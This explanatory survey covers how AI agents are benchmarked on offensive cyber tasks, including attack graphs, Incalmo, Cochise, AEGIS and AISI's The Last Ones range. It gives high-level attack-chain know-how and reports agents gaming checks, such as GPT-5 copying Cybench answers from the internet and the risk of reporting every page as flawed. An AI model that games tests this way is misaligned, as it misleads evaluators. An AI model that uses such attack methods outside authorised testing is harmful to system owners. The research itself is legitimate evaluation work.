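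Some researchers grade an agent's work separately from its result. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) discuss two examples in *From Controlled to the Wild*. PentestEval compares an agent's output at each stage of an attack with experts' annotations, and PentestJudge scores the record of a run against a detailed list of operational objectives. These methods help diagnose where an agent goes wrong, but Conde and colleagues object that the methods measure how closely the agent follows an expected procedure, so an agent that finds a valid flaw by an unexpected route might lose marks.

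### Ways to check a finding

The most direct check is to replay the proof on a fresh copy of the target. For the invoice page, this takes seconds. If the claim involves several flaws, the tester has to replay the whole sequence, because the flaws may not combine as claimed. Peng and colleagues found that agents completed the chain in only about 17% of runs on a challenge that required chaining vulnerabilities.

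Replaying an exploit confirms its effect but not the agent's explanation of it. A replay can also fail even when the flaw is real, for example if the attack depends on timing or on a setting the agent did not record. On a live system, a replay may repeat any harm the original attack caused. In Ho's simulated water-treatment plant, the system passed only 17% of its regular checks during Claude Haiku's run, which would make that run too risky to repeat on a real plant.

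Testers can also run the proof on versions of the program from before and after a fix, as CyberGym does. This check is impossible for a flaw that nobody has fixed, and its reliability depends on the fix. Suppose the shop switches to random invoice numbers. The request for invoice 1043 then fails on the new version, so the comparison looks like a success, although the server still doesn't check who is asking.

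If the testers control the target, they can look for traces of the attack. For example, before the test they might put an invoice containing a random code in another customer's account. An agent that reports the code has almost certainly read the invoice, but it might have guessed an administrator's password instead of changing the number in the web address. The testers also have to predict which data an attacker would reach, since an attack that reaches none of the marked data won't reveal a code.

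When a target has many flaws, testers can match the agent's reports to a list of known flaws. Conde and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, did this for 108 flaws in three deliberately vulnerable web applications. A language model compares each report with the list and proposes every entry that could match. An algorithm then pairs reports with entries to make as many matches as possible, using each report and each entry only once. Suppose report A could describe the flaw in the invoice page or a similar one in the order page, while report B fits only the invoice page. The algorithm assigns A to the order page and B to the invoice page, so both count. If the agent reports the same flaw twice, it gets credit only once.

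A weakness of this method is that a real flaw missing from the list counts as a false alarm until an expert notices the omission. Such omissions are likely, because even simple targets can have more flaws than their designers intended. One of the three applications was a capture-the-flag exercise, which is usually scored on a single flag, but the researchers' list for it has 20 flaws. The entries also need to be specific enough not to match reports of other flaws, but general enough to include agents that found the same flaw in a different way.

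Conde and colleagues tested nine combinations of agent and model, with three runs each. None found every known flaw in a single run. Pooling the three runs helped some agents much more than others. It nearly doubled the number of known flaws found by the agent Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while false alarms stayed fairly low. PentAGI, with the same model, accumulated so many false alarms that its pooled score on a measure favouring accuracy fell below its single-run average. This can happen when an agent finds the same real flaws in every run but reports different false ones. If each run reports the same 10 real flaws and 10 new false ones, half the reports from one run are correct, but only a quarter of the pooled reports are.

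Human experts can judge what automated checks miss, including whether the stated cause makes sense and whether the repair would work. The main drawback of expert review is the labor it requires. Peng and colleagues needed more than 15 researchers and four months to review about 1,500 records of runs. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review only new kinds of unmatched findings and the list entries that cause confusion. Software can then rescore all the earlier runs.

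Testers increasingly use a second model as a judge to reduce this work. Conde and colleagues compared several such judges with experts' verdicts on 50 findings, half of them real and half false. GPT-5.4 Mini made about one mistake on average, labeling a real finding as a duplicate. The researchers selected the 50 findings from a larger set, however, so the result may not hold for ambiguous reports. The judge also compares the report with a written list and does not test the target itself. Without a list or a record of the commands the agent ran, it would have little evidence beyond the agent's own account.

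### Passing the test without doing the task

Each of these checks measures something slightly different from what the testers want to know, so an agent can pass the check without doing the task. When GPT-5 took Cybench answers from the internet, for example, its flags were correct but didn't show any hacking ability. The ExploitGym agents that took control through a different flaw showed skill, but not at the task they were given.

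A scorer that counts only matches with known flaws rewards indiscriminate reporting. If the invented shop has 50 pages and one lacks a permission check, an agent can report a missing check on all 50 and be sure to include the real one. This strategy would do well on Ho's main score for ability, which counts only matches. Conde and colleagues also measure the share of reports that are correct, which would be 2% in this example.

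An agent that does almost nothing can score well on safety because it causes no damage. Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3 kept both of Ho's targets running throughout and exposed no personal data, but they found very few flaws. Ho therefore reports safety separately from the number of flaws found, and argues that a model that refuses to act should get no credit for being safe.

### FrontierCyber: a test without an answer key

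Testers who know where the flaws are can check an agent's claims much more easily, but they can then measure only how well it finds flaws they already know about. *FrontierCyber*, from the AI security lab Irregular, describes a benchmark that mostly does without known answers. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* reports that Irregular released the first version of the design in June 2026. The targets include physical phones, databases and online services with their normal defences in place. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. Some challenges use old software with known vulnerabilities, but Irregular labels these separately because they measure exploitation rather than discovery.

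Every model gets the same starting position, tools, budget and goal. In one challenge, the agent controls a phone app with no special permissions and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder by any route it chooses. Irregular hides a value on each target that an agent can obtain only by reaching the goal, so a complete success is easy to confirm.

The difficulty is harder to establish. Testers who plant a flaw know roughly how hard it is to find, but here nobody knows in advance what a solution would look like. Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty and places each challenge in one of four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite). It considers the programming language, how much of the code the agent can see, how thoroughly others have already searched the code, how often they have found flaws, the likely number of steps and the strength of the defences. For a phone, Irregular starts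 with the score for the most similar software, such as a browser, and adjusts it for the device and the goal.

After the runs, Irregular compares its predictions with what the models achieved. A single failure is ambiguous, since the model may be too weak or the target may have no flaw that anyone could exploit within the budget. Irregular therefore draws conclusions only from the whole set of challenges. This evens out random errors, but not a systematic one. If every model failed on most of the Medium challenges, Irregular could not tell from the results alone whether the models were weak or the band was wrong.

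Irregular detects partial progress by placing markers, such as unusual file names and database entries, on the target. For example, one phone has an app with a unique name. A web browser has no legitimate way to list the other apps on the phone, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning during a browser attack, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions. That would point to an unknown vulnerability even if the model never reached its goal. However, a model that obtained the list of apps without writing down the name might get no credit.

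Models can also earn partial credit for identifying a promising place to attack, finding a real vulnerability or building one component of an exploit. Experts judge the cases that software cannot settle, and a scoring agent helps them read the records. The agent uses criteria based on expert-graded examples, but only evidence from the target can establish a complete success.

Real systems change, so Irregular ties every result to a snapshot, meaning a fixed set of challenges, software versions and scoring rules. A snapshot still gets easier over time because researchers publish flaws in its software. Irregular therefore does not consider a June run of one model comparable to a September run of another.

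In the first runs, models solved some challenges, made progress on others and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in several systems. On one phone, a model combined several vulnerabilities to reach private information. Irregular also reports that newer generations of models did measurably better. But it published the design without success rates and was still reporting the vulnerabilities to the affected companies, so outsiders could not yet check the findings or the difficulty predictions.

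## Mapping attacks across machines: CyberBattleSim, Incalmo and Cochise

An intruder can rarely reach everything in a network through one vulnerability. A company's customer records may be on a database server that accepts connections only from inside the company, so the intruder has to take over another machine first and continue from there. An agent attacking a network has to choose that machine, then work out which of the passwords, addresses and flaws it has found will get it further into the network. Security researchers represent this problem with an attack graph.

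### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a diagram of all known attack paths through a network. Its nodes are machines, or states of the whole attack, and its edges are the steps an attacker could take. Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which was impractical for large networks. In 2002, Oleg Sheyner, Jeannette Wing and colleagues generated them automatically with a model checker, a program that checks whether a system can reach any state that breaks a rule. Their rule was that the attacker must never reach the goal, so every sequence of steps that broke it was an attack path.

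A program needs two kinds of data to build the graph. Scans show which software each machine runs and which known flaws it may have. Access rules, such as firewall settings, show which machines can connect to which services. The program draws an edge from one machine to another if the first can reach a vulnerable service on the second, or a service for which the attacker has a password. For example, outdated software on a public web server produces an edge from the internet to that server. If the same software runs on a server behind the firewall, there is no edge from the internet, but there is one from every machine the firewall lets through.

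*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines such a graph precisely enough for a computer to search. The state is the set of shells the attacker holds. A shell is a command-line session on a machine, with or without administrator privileges. Each exploit has four parts: the shells it requires, the connections it needs, the shells it adds if it works, and a confidence between 0 and 1 that it will work. The attacker starts with one shell on a machine outside the network and can use any exploit whose requirements are met.

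Under this definition, the graph grows quickly as machines are added. The network in *AEGIS* had 46 machines, so there were 92 possible shells and up to 2^92 (about 5 × 10^27) sets of them. Most of those sets are unreachable in practice, but there are still far too many reachable ones to list.

The number of paths grows quickly too. Suppose an attacker can move directly between any two machines in a network and never visits one twice. With *n* machines besides the entry point and the target, the number of possible paths from one to the other is 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1) + … + *n*!, which is 16 when *n* is 3, 326 when *n* is 5 and 9,864,101 when *n* is 10. If each step can use either of two exploits, every four-step path allows 16 attacks. Firewalls reduce these numbers by blocking connections between machines, which is one reason companies divide their networks into segments.

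In 2002, Paul Ammann and colleagues proposed simplifying the problem by assuming that an attacker never loses anything already gained, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. The program only has to work out which shells the attacker can eventually obtain, and a network of 46 machines has at most 92 of them. The assumption fails if an exploit crashes a machine that the attacker needs later.

### A worked example

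Imagine a network with a web server, an employee's workstation and a database. An attacker outside wants to reach the database, and each step has some chance of working:

- Outside to web server: 0.6
- Web server to database: 0.3
- Web server to workstation: 0.5
- Workstation to database: 0.4

The attacker has two routes from the web server to the database. The direct route fails with probability 0.7. The route through the workstation works with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it fails with probability 0.8. If the steps are independent, both routes fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The attacker's overall chance of reaching the database is therefore 0.6 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.264.

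Adding the chances of the two complete paths gives 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, which is too high because it double-counts the cases where both paths work.

The company can use the same calculation to decide what to fix first. Closing the direct link between the web server and the database reduces the attacker's chance to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while closing the link through the workstation reduces it only to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Halving the chance of a break-in at the web server would reduce it to 0.132, which is nearly as good as closing the direct link, and would also protect everything else behind that server.

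But the two routes may not be independent. With the same four numbers, the attacker's true chance could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.30, depending on how the routes are related. Suppose both need the same administrator's password, and the workstation route works only when the direct one does. The workstation then adds nothing to the attacker's chance, which is 0.18, and closing that link would be a waste of effort. If the two routes never both work, the chance is 0.30.

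The numbers also combine chance with missing knowledge about the machines. A particular web server either has a usable flaw or does not, so an attacker who fails with one exploit will often fail with it again. The calculation also leaves out active defenders. A defender who notices a failed attempt on the database might disconnect the web server, which would end both routes.

### CyberBattleSim

A defender drawing an attack graph can see the whole network, but an attacker sees only what the attack has uncovered so far. CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, simulates the attacker's position. Its designers specify the machines, their connections and their vulnerabilities. At any point, the agent can see which machines it has discovered, which it controls and which passwords it has collected.

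The agent can take three kinds of action: exploit a flaw on a machine it already controls, for instance to search for saved passwords; attack another machine it has discovered; or connect to one with a stolen password. Microsoft built CyberBattleSim for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer of the simulated network sets the reward for taking over each machine, so a database can bring a larger reward than an ordinary desktop.

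*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) turned the simulator into a text game for language models. At each step, the model reads a structured description of the part of the network it has discovered, writes one action and receives the result. It has 100 steps to take over every machine. The game was run on two networks. One is a chain of 12 machines in which the way from each machine to the next follows a regular pattern. The other is less regular and is based on a capture-the-flag exercise. The table gives the share of machines each model controlled at the end of a run, averaged over five runs.

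| Model | Chain | Irregular network |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 17% |
| o1-preview | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 50% |
| o3 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 90% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 100% | 77% |

Several models mastered the chain, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over the whole irregular network every time. It used an average of 75 of the 100 allowed steps, so the limit may have stopped slower models that were still making progress. Reasoning models had no clear advantage, and o3 did slightly worse than random choice on the irregular network.

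The instructions also affected the scores. When the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step before choosing an action, its average over the two networks rose from 56% to 73%. The same change reduced Llama 3.1 70B's average from 61% to 45%. With only a few runs per network, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Because a 2025 model already scored 100% on both networks, this version of the test cannot distinguish between that model and anything stronger.

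### From ready-made moves to real machines

In CyberBattleSim, exploits are predefined actions. The agent names the target and the type of attack, and the simulator looks up the result. An agent that chooses attacks well in the simulator can still do poorly on a real machine, where it has to identify the software version, choose a tool and give it the right settings, recognise from the output whether the attack worked, and keep its access long enough to use it.

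Real networks also behave in ways that simulators usually leave out. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) gives three examples. A password guess that is wrong by one character can count toward locking the account, which may close off a route for the attacker. An exploit may work only some of the time and may crash the target, which rules out every later step that depended on that machine. Some attacks depend on an employee doing something, such as opening a shared folder, so the attacker has to wait for it to happen.

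A designer could add each of these effects to a simulator, but would have to think of it in advance and decide how often it should happen. Tung and colleagues cite earlier research on this reality gap, which found that attack policies trained in simulators transferred poorly to real networks.

CyberBattleSim therefore mostly measures planning. A high score shows that a model can keep track of a partly known network and use a password found on one machine to log in to another. A low score may be more informative, because a model that does poorly with predefined actions is unlikely to do better when it also has to work out how to carry them out.

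### Incalmo and MHBench

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, tests that separation between planning and execution on real software. It introduces MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The goal is to steal data files in 10 of the networks and to gain full control of key machines in the other 30. Each network has 2 to 48 of these critical assets, and a complete attack takes 5 to 104 tasks.

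One network imitates the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which the attackers did their damage by combining ordinary weaknesses. They broke into public web servers through a flaw that had been disclosed two months earlier. On one of those servers they found passwords stored as plain text, which they used to get into the database servers and steal data from 48 databases.

The researchers first tried existing systems on 10 of the networks, with five attempts at each for most systems. In the simplest system, ExpertPromptShell, the model reads instructions written with an expert's help and then types commands directly. It was the only system that obtained any critical assets, and it did so in two of the 10 networks. PentestGPT, the human-guided system from 2023, stopped after at most six commands. Caldera, a widely used attack tool without a language model, also obtained no critical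 assets.

Singer and colleagues compared the records with reference solutions to see what had gone wrong:

- **Irrelevant work.** Depending on the model and network, 47–90% of the tasks in ExpertPromptShell's runs had no part in a successful attack. PentestGPT often tried to erase traces on the attacker's own machine, where nobody was looking.
- **Faulty commands.** Another 6–41% of the tasks were useful but the model carried them out incorrectly. A single failed exploit could hide every machine behind the one it was meant to open.
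- **Fragile access.** The model often repeated an exploit every time it wanted to run a command on a captured machine, instead of establishing a lasting connection. This became less reliable with each additional machine in the chain.
- **Too much text.** In one run, 108 commands filled the model's context with 54,000 tokens. One command alone returned more than 30,000 characters of file names.

Incalmo addresses these problems by separating planning from execution. The language model chooses among five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and steal data. It writes its choices as short programs, which can apply the same task to many machines at once. Conventional software then carries out each task with established tools and a library of known exploits.

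Three further components support the model. The first keeps a database of everything the attack has discovered, so the model can look up facts instead of rereading old output. The second maintains lasting connections to captured machines. The third builds an attack graph from the current state of the database and lists possible paths to a target. Each new scan can add machines and edges to the graph. This third component uses a simple exhaustive search, which the researchers found fast enough for networks of hundreds of machines.

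In a run on the Equifax-like network, Claude Sonnet 4 ordered a scan of the public servers and took over one of them. That server gave it no way further into the network, so the model searched another and found passwords for the databases. It then took over the databases and copied the data out through a web server. The model chose the order of these steps, while Incalmo's software found the exploits and a route for sending the data back to the attacker.

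With Sonnet 4, Incalmo obtained at least one critical asset in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 of 40 for ExpertPromptShell using the same model. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Campus Technology's *Research* (2025) gives a figure of nine networks out of ten, from before the researchers expanded the benchmark.

Most of the 37 successes were partial. A network counts as a success if the system obtains at least one asset in any of five attempts. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts in 28 networks, but it obtained every asset in only nine, even when the researchers pooled the attempts. In some runs, the model took one asset and stopped, although it could have used the attack graph to find further paths.

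All three networks where Incalmo failed required one scan from outside and another from inside. The two scans can give different results, so human testers survey a network again after gaining a foothold, but the model did not seem to take this into account.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered. Without the attack graph and database, the models succeeded in one to five fewer of the 10 selected networks. Without the five high-level tasks, none of the 10 models tested succeeded in any of the networks, even though they could still choose from 19 smaller predefined actions, including some ready-made exploits. The predefined actions therefore had to be large enough that the models did not have to assemble long sequences of them.

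This design affected the results more than model size did. Smaller models using Incalmo, such as Claude Haiku 3.5, together succeeded in nine of the 10 networks, while larger models using ExpertPromptShell succeeded in two. A weak result from a model tested on its own can therefore greatly understate what it could do with better software around it.

The language model was only partly responsible for Incalmo's results. Human experts wrote the code that performs the attacks, and the system handles only known vulnerabilities. Incalmo's developers also built the benchmark and the exploit library, which probably favours the system. When they replaced all the conventional task software with agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system failed in all three networks they tried. When they replaced only the software for moving between machines, it still succeeded in all three.

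These results are also from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers could not test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5 because safeguards blocked the attacks. Stronger models may need less help with commands. None of the networks had an active defender.

### Cochise

Cochise gives the model much more freedom. Happe and Cito, of TU Wien, let the model run any command on a Kali Linux machine and use whatever tools it finds there or installs. The target is Game of Active Directory, a deliberately vulnerable network that others had built to train human testers. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts, machines and permissions. It divides them into domains, and whoever controls a domain's administrator account controls every machine in that domain.

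The test network has five Windows servers in three domains, and simulated employees who generate activity every few minutes. The attacker's machine is already connected to the internal network, a setup penetration testers call an assumed breach. Cochise starts without a password but has a list of likely usernames, which a real attacker might compile from public sources.

Cochise divides the work between two models. The planner, OpenAI's o1, maintains a tree of finished and open tasks and picks the next task. The executor, GPT-4o, turns that task into commands, reads the output and tries again, for at most 10 rounds. It then reports to the planner and retains no history of the task, so any information needed later has to be in the planner's tree.

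Happe and Cito made six runs and stopped each one after two hours. Cochise took over at least one user account in every run, with an average of 1.8, and captured five different accounts across all the runs. On average, 6.5 promising leads remained when a run ended, so two hours was probably too short to show everything the system could do.

Cochise made this progress even though 36% of its commands were invalid. Some had missing or incorrect settings, which usually produced a clear error message that the executor could learn from. Others were harder to correct because the tool accepted the settings and then returned a misleading message, such as a network error. Calls to one password-cracking program failed 94% of the time because the agent gave it unusable data.

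The system did better at searching files in shared folders for clues, a tedious job that conventional scanners do not attempt. It recognised a password inside a script every time it examined that script. It missed a subtler clue in a message between two employees, where a single word hinted at a password. It identified both employees but did not connect them to their accounts.

Game of Active Directory is public, so its solutions may have been in the models' training data. Happe and Cito looked for attacks that used a password before the agent could have discovered it, and found none. That is good evidence against simple copying, although memorized solutions could still help in less visible ways, such as by indicating which part of the network to attack first. The usernames come from *Game of Thrones*, and the planner identified this and suggested matching passwords, which an attacker could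 do without having seen the solutions.

An average Cochise run cost $23.16, 94% of which paid for the planner. Happe and Cito report a cost of $17.47 per captured account, the average of the six runs' individual figures. Dividing the total cost by all 11 captures gives about $12.60, and dividing it by the five different accounts gives about $28. All three figures are low next to the $100–300 an hour that penetration-testing companies charge. But a human tester usually aims to control a whole domain and then explains to the customer what to repair, so the comparison overstates Cochise's advantage.

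The cost also excludes the test network. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report*, a guide to repeating the experiments, Happe and Cito (2026) report that the network needs about 48 gigabytes of memory and 190 gigabytes of disk space. Installing it takes two to three hours. Because the attacks change and damage the network, they recommend rebuilding it after every run, whereas a simulator can reset instantly.

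Results have improved considerably with newer models. In April 2026, Happe reported in netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* that a recent version of Cochise using Google's Gemini 3 Flash reliably took control of one or two of the three domains for less than two euros. Controlling a domain is a much bigger achievement than capturing an ordinary account. Both the model and the software had changed since the first experiments, so this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

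*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) offers a 630-line version of the program as a simple baseline to help answer that question. Researchers can change the model while keeping the program, or compare a more elaborate design with the baseline to see whether the additions help. Happe and Cito also published recordings of runs for people who cannot set up the network themselves.

### A larger network and a tested map

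Cochise did much worse on a network its designers had not chosen. Tung and colleagues work for the Singapore Armed Forces, which run large exercises to train cyber defenders. Before building their own system, they tested Cochise and OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, on the 46-machine network from a 2025 exercise. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than those in the original Cochise experiments. Each tool ran three times, for 2 to 5.5 hours per run.

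Cochise and OpenHands both found machines, services and possible vulnerabilities, but neither moved from one machine to another inside the network. Cochise never got in, while OpenHands got in on all three runs but lost its connection eight times in total. Each time, it repeated the exploit and carried on without making the connection more stable.

This was a harder starting position for Cochise, whose designers had assumed that the attacker was already inside. Technical problems with the network also ended the runs, so longer runs might have gone further. The models kept track of their work well and failed mostly through poor judgement. Cochise dismissed exploits because a version number did not match, although the researchers say an experienced tester would have tried them. It also spent its time on minor flaws in one web server instead of looking at other machines. OpenHands searched only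 one internal address range. These comparisons rely on the researchers' own view of what an expert would do.

Their system, AEGIS, avoids many of these decisions because it has full access to the network. It lists the software on every machine and tests the connections from each machine to every other. An AI model then searches the internet for published exploits that might fit. AEGIS tries each exploit separately from a nearby machine and checks whether it worked by looking for a file the exploit should have created. Only exploits that pass this test become edges in its attack graph. A conventional graph built from scan results may include edges for exploits that look possible but would fail in practice.

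Exploits tested individually can still fail when combined, so AEGIS also runs the complete attack. It searches for a path with Monte Carlo tree search. At each point, it chooses between steps that have worked well and steps it has seldom tried, carries one out and uses the result to update its estimates. If an exploit fails, AEGIS won't repeat it from the same position, but it can go back and try another route. Each action takes 10 to 20 minutes, so 100 attempts would take roughly a day. Screening the exploits beforehand eliminates many of those attempts.

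AEGIS found working paths through several machines, including one that took over the server controlling a whole domain. The organisers used three of its paths in the exercise, with two combined into one scenario. The two resulting scenarios compromised three and four machines, while those written by human experts compromised 11 and 28. Much of the difference came from the human attackers gaining domain-wide control and then spreading to many machines at once, which AEGIS does not attempt. AEGIS also relied mainly on published software flaws, while the experts more often exploited weaknesses in how Active Directory works.

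The exercise was for training, and the 75 defenders in the analysis rated the two kinds of scenario about equally for learning, challenge, engagement and believability. AEGIS also reduced the work from months to days. Its success depended on access that an outside attacker would not have, so it is better evidence of what a network's owner could automate than of what an intruder could do.

AEGIS combines a language model with a separate search procedure, and a language model can also be combined with a classical planner. This is a program that takes a list of possible actions, each with its required conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. For example, "log in to the database" might require a password and a connection, and result in control of the database. The planner keeps a record of known passwords and only chooses steps whose conditions are met, but someone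 must describe every action in advance. ChainReactor, an earlier system that Happe and Cito discuss, found chains of weaknesses with such a planner, but people had to write its rules and carry out the attacks.

CHECKMATE, a framework from 2025, combines classical planning with language-model agents. The planner provides a structured plan, which the model might otherwise lose track of during a long attack, and the agents run tools and interpret their output. Incalmo also divides the work, but it leaves the planning to the model and gives the execution to conventional software. CHECKMATE's planner can still go wrong if an agent misreads a result. For example, if an agent records a failed login as successful, the planner will plan the rest of the attack from a machine the attacker doesn't control.

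## A planted 32-step attack: The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far a language model can get through a long attack without a planner like CHECKMATE's or prepared actions like Incalmo's. The model works in a simple scaffold and must choose and carry out every step itself. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, contains a complete planted route to the goal, so an agent that fails has either missed part of the route or run out of budget.

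AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute found these too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced models, so it moved to custom networks. In a statement in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits a security company with helping to design and build the networks.

### The network and the score

The Last Ones imitates a small company network, with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with a connection to the network but no password or account, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It must then complete a chain of 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking control of it. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human expert would need 20 hours to do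 the same.

AISI gives partial credit by counting the steps an agent completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* explains that, during the run, the agent learns only whether it has finished the whole attack. It therefore can't use the step count as a guide.

The steps are not equal amounts of work, however. The best run by Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, equates them to roughly 6 hours of a 14-hour job for a human, or 43%. (He uses 14 hours for the whole attack, not 20.) The later steps generally take longer, so a step count makes an agent look closer to finishing than it is.

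AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. The attack has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The agent has to get through ordinary IT systems first, and the strongest models of April 2026 got stuck in them. Their failures were therefore poor evidence about their skill with industrial equipment.

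### Results from April to July 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI reported that it completed 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The three complete runs account for more than three quarters of the difference between the two averages. In its other seven runs, Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

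OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder reported 2 complete runs out of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives 3 out of 10. GPT-5.5 averaged about 22 steps. Anyone could use it through ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

In May, AISI also published results for a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that many early comparisons used the weaker checkpoint, although the companies with access to Mythos Preview had received the stronger one. People who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were often right about the weaker checkpoint.

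By the summer, completing the range was no longer unusual. CAISI reported that four publicly released models with private weights had completed it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. The leading US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps.

### What ten runs can establish

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs might have a true success rate well above or below 30%. If every run has the same chance of success and the runs are independent, a Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. With *p* as the observed share of successes, *n* as the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are:

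(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, this is (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The same formula gives these intervals for the other results:

| Result on The Last Ones | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Mythos Preview (first checkpoint), GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
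| Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Best result reported by CAISI | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview could have the same true success rate. Their intervals, for 3 and 6 successes, overlap between 31% and 60%. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the checkpoints were equally good and 9 of their 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time.

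The newer checkpoint is still probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower and Epoch AI found it much stronger on other benchmarks, but ten runs are too few to measure how much better. AISI would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

Ten failures in a row also don't prove that a model can't do the task. If Opus 4.6 had a one-in-ten chance of completing the range on each attempt, it would still fail all ten about 35% of the time.

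The results are also uncertain because every run attacks the same network, and more runs would not reduce this uncertainty. An agent may happen to know the right tool for one difficult step and succeed repeatedly, then fail on a network with different flaws. The intervals measure only the chance variation between runs on The Last Ones.

### How the token budget changes the score

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports an experiment with Irregular on shorter tasks. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

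For example, AISI suggests that a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Tests with large token budgets therefore reveal abilities that tests with small ones miss, but each further gain requires many more tokens than the last.

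AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed to finish in a test capped at 10 million.

For many cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens an agent used in a successful run with the time a skilled human would need. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute and millions on tasks that take an hour. Token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The relationship varies a lot between tasks, but it explains why a fixed token budget tends to cut off the longest ones first.

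The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at the limit of 100 million tokens, so its score is a lower bound on what it can do. AISI expected it to do better with larger budgets.

A larger token budget does not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* examined five models on the range and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off. The researchers counted a model as level if it had recently gained less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, whereas Mythos Preview levelled off near the end. More tokens would probably add little for either model with the same scaffold. A better scaffold might still help, so even a level score is a lower bound on what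 a model can do.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers of closed models can monitor users, block attacks and withdraw access. Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer loses those controls, and users can often remove its trained refusals. The time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open one therefore gives defenders a chance to prepare.

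AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released that February. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

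GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the step counts alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining such a long task. AISI treats the range as weaker evidence about the lag than the short tasks provide, because it has so few ranges.

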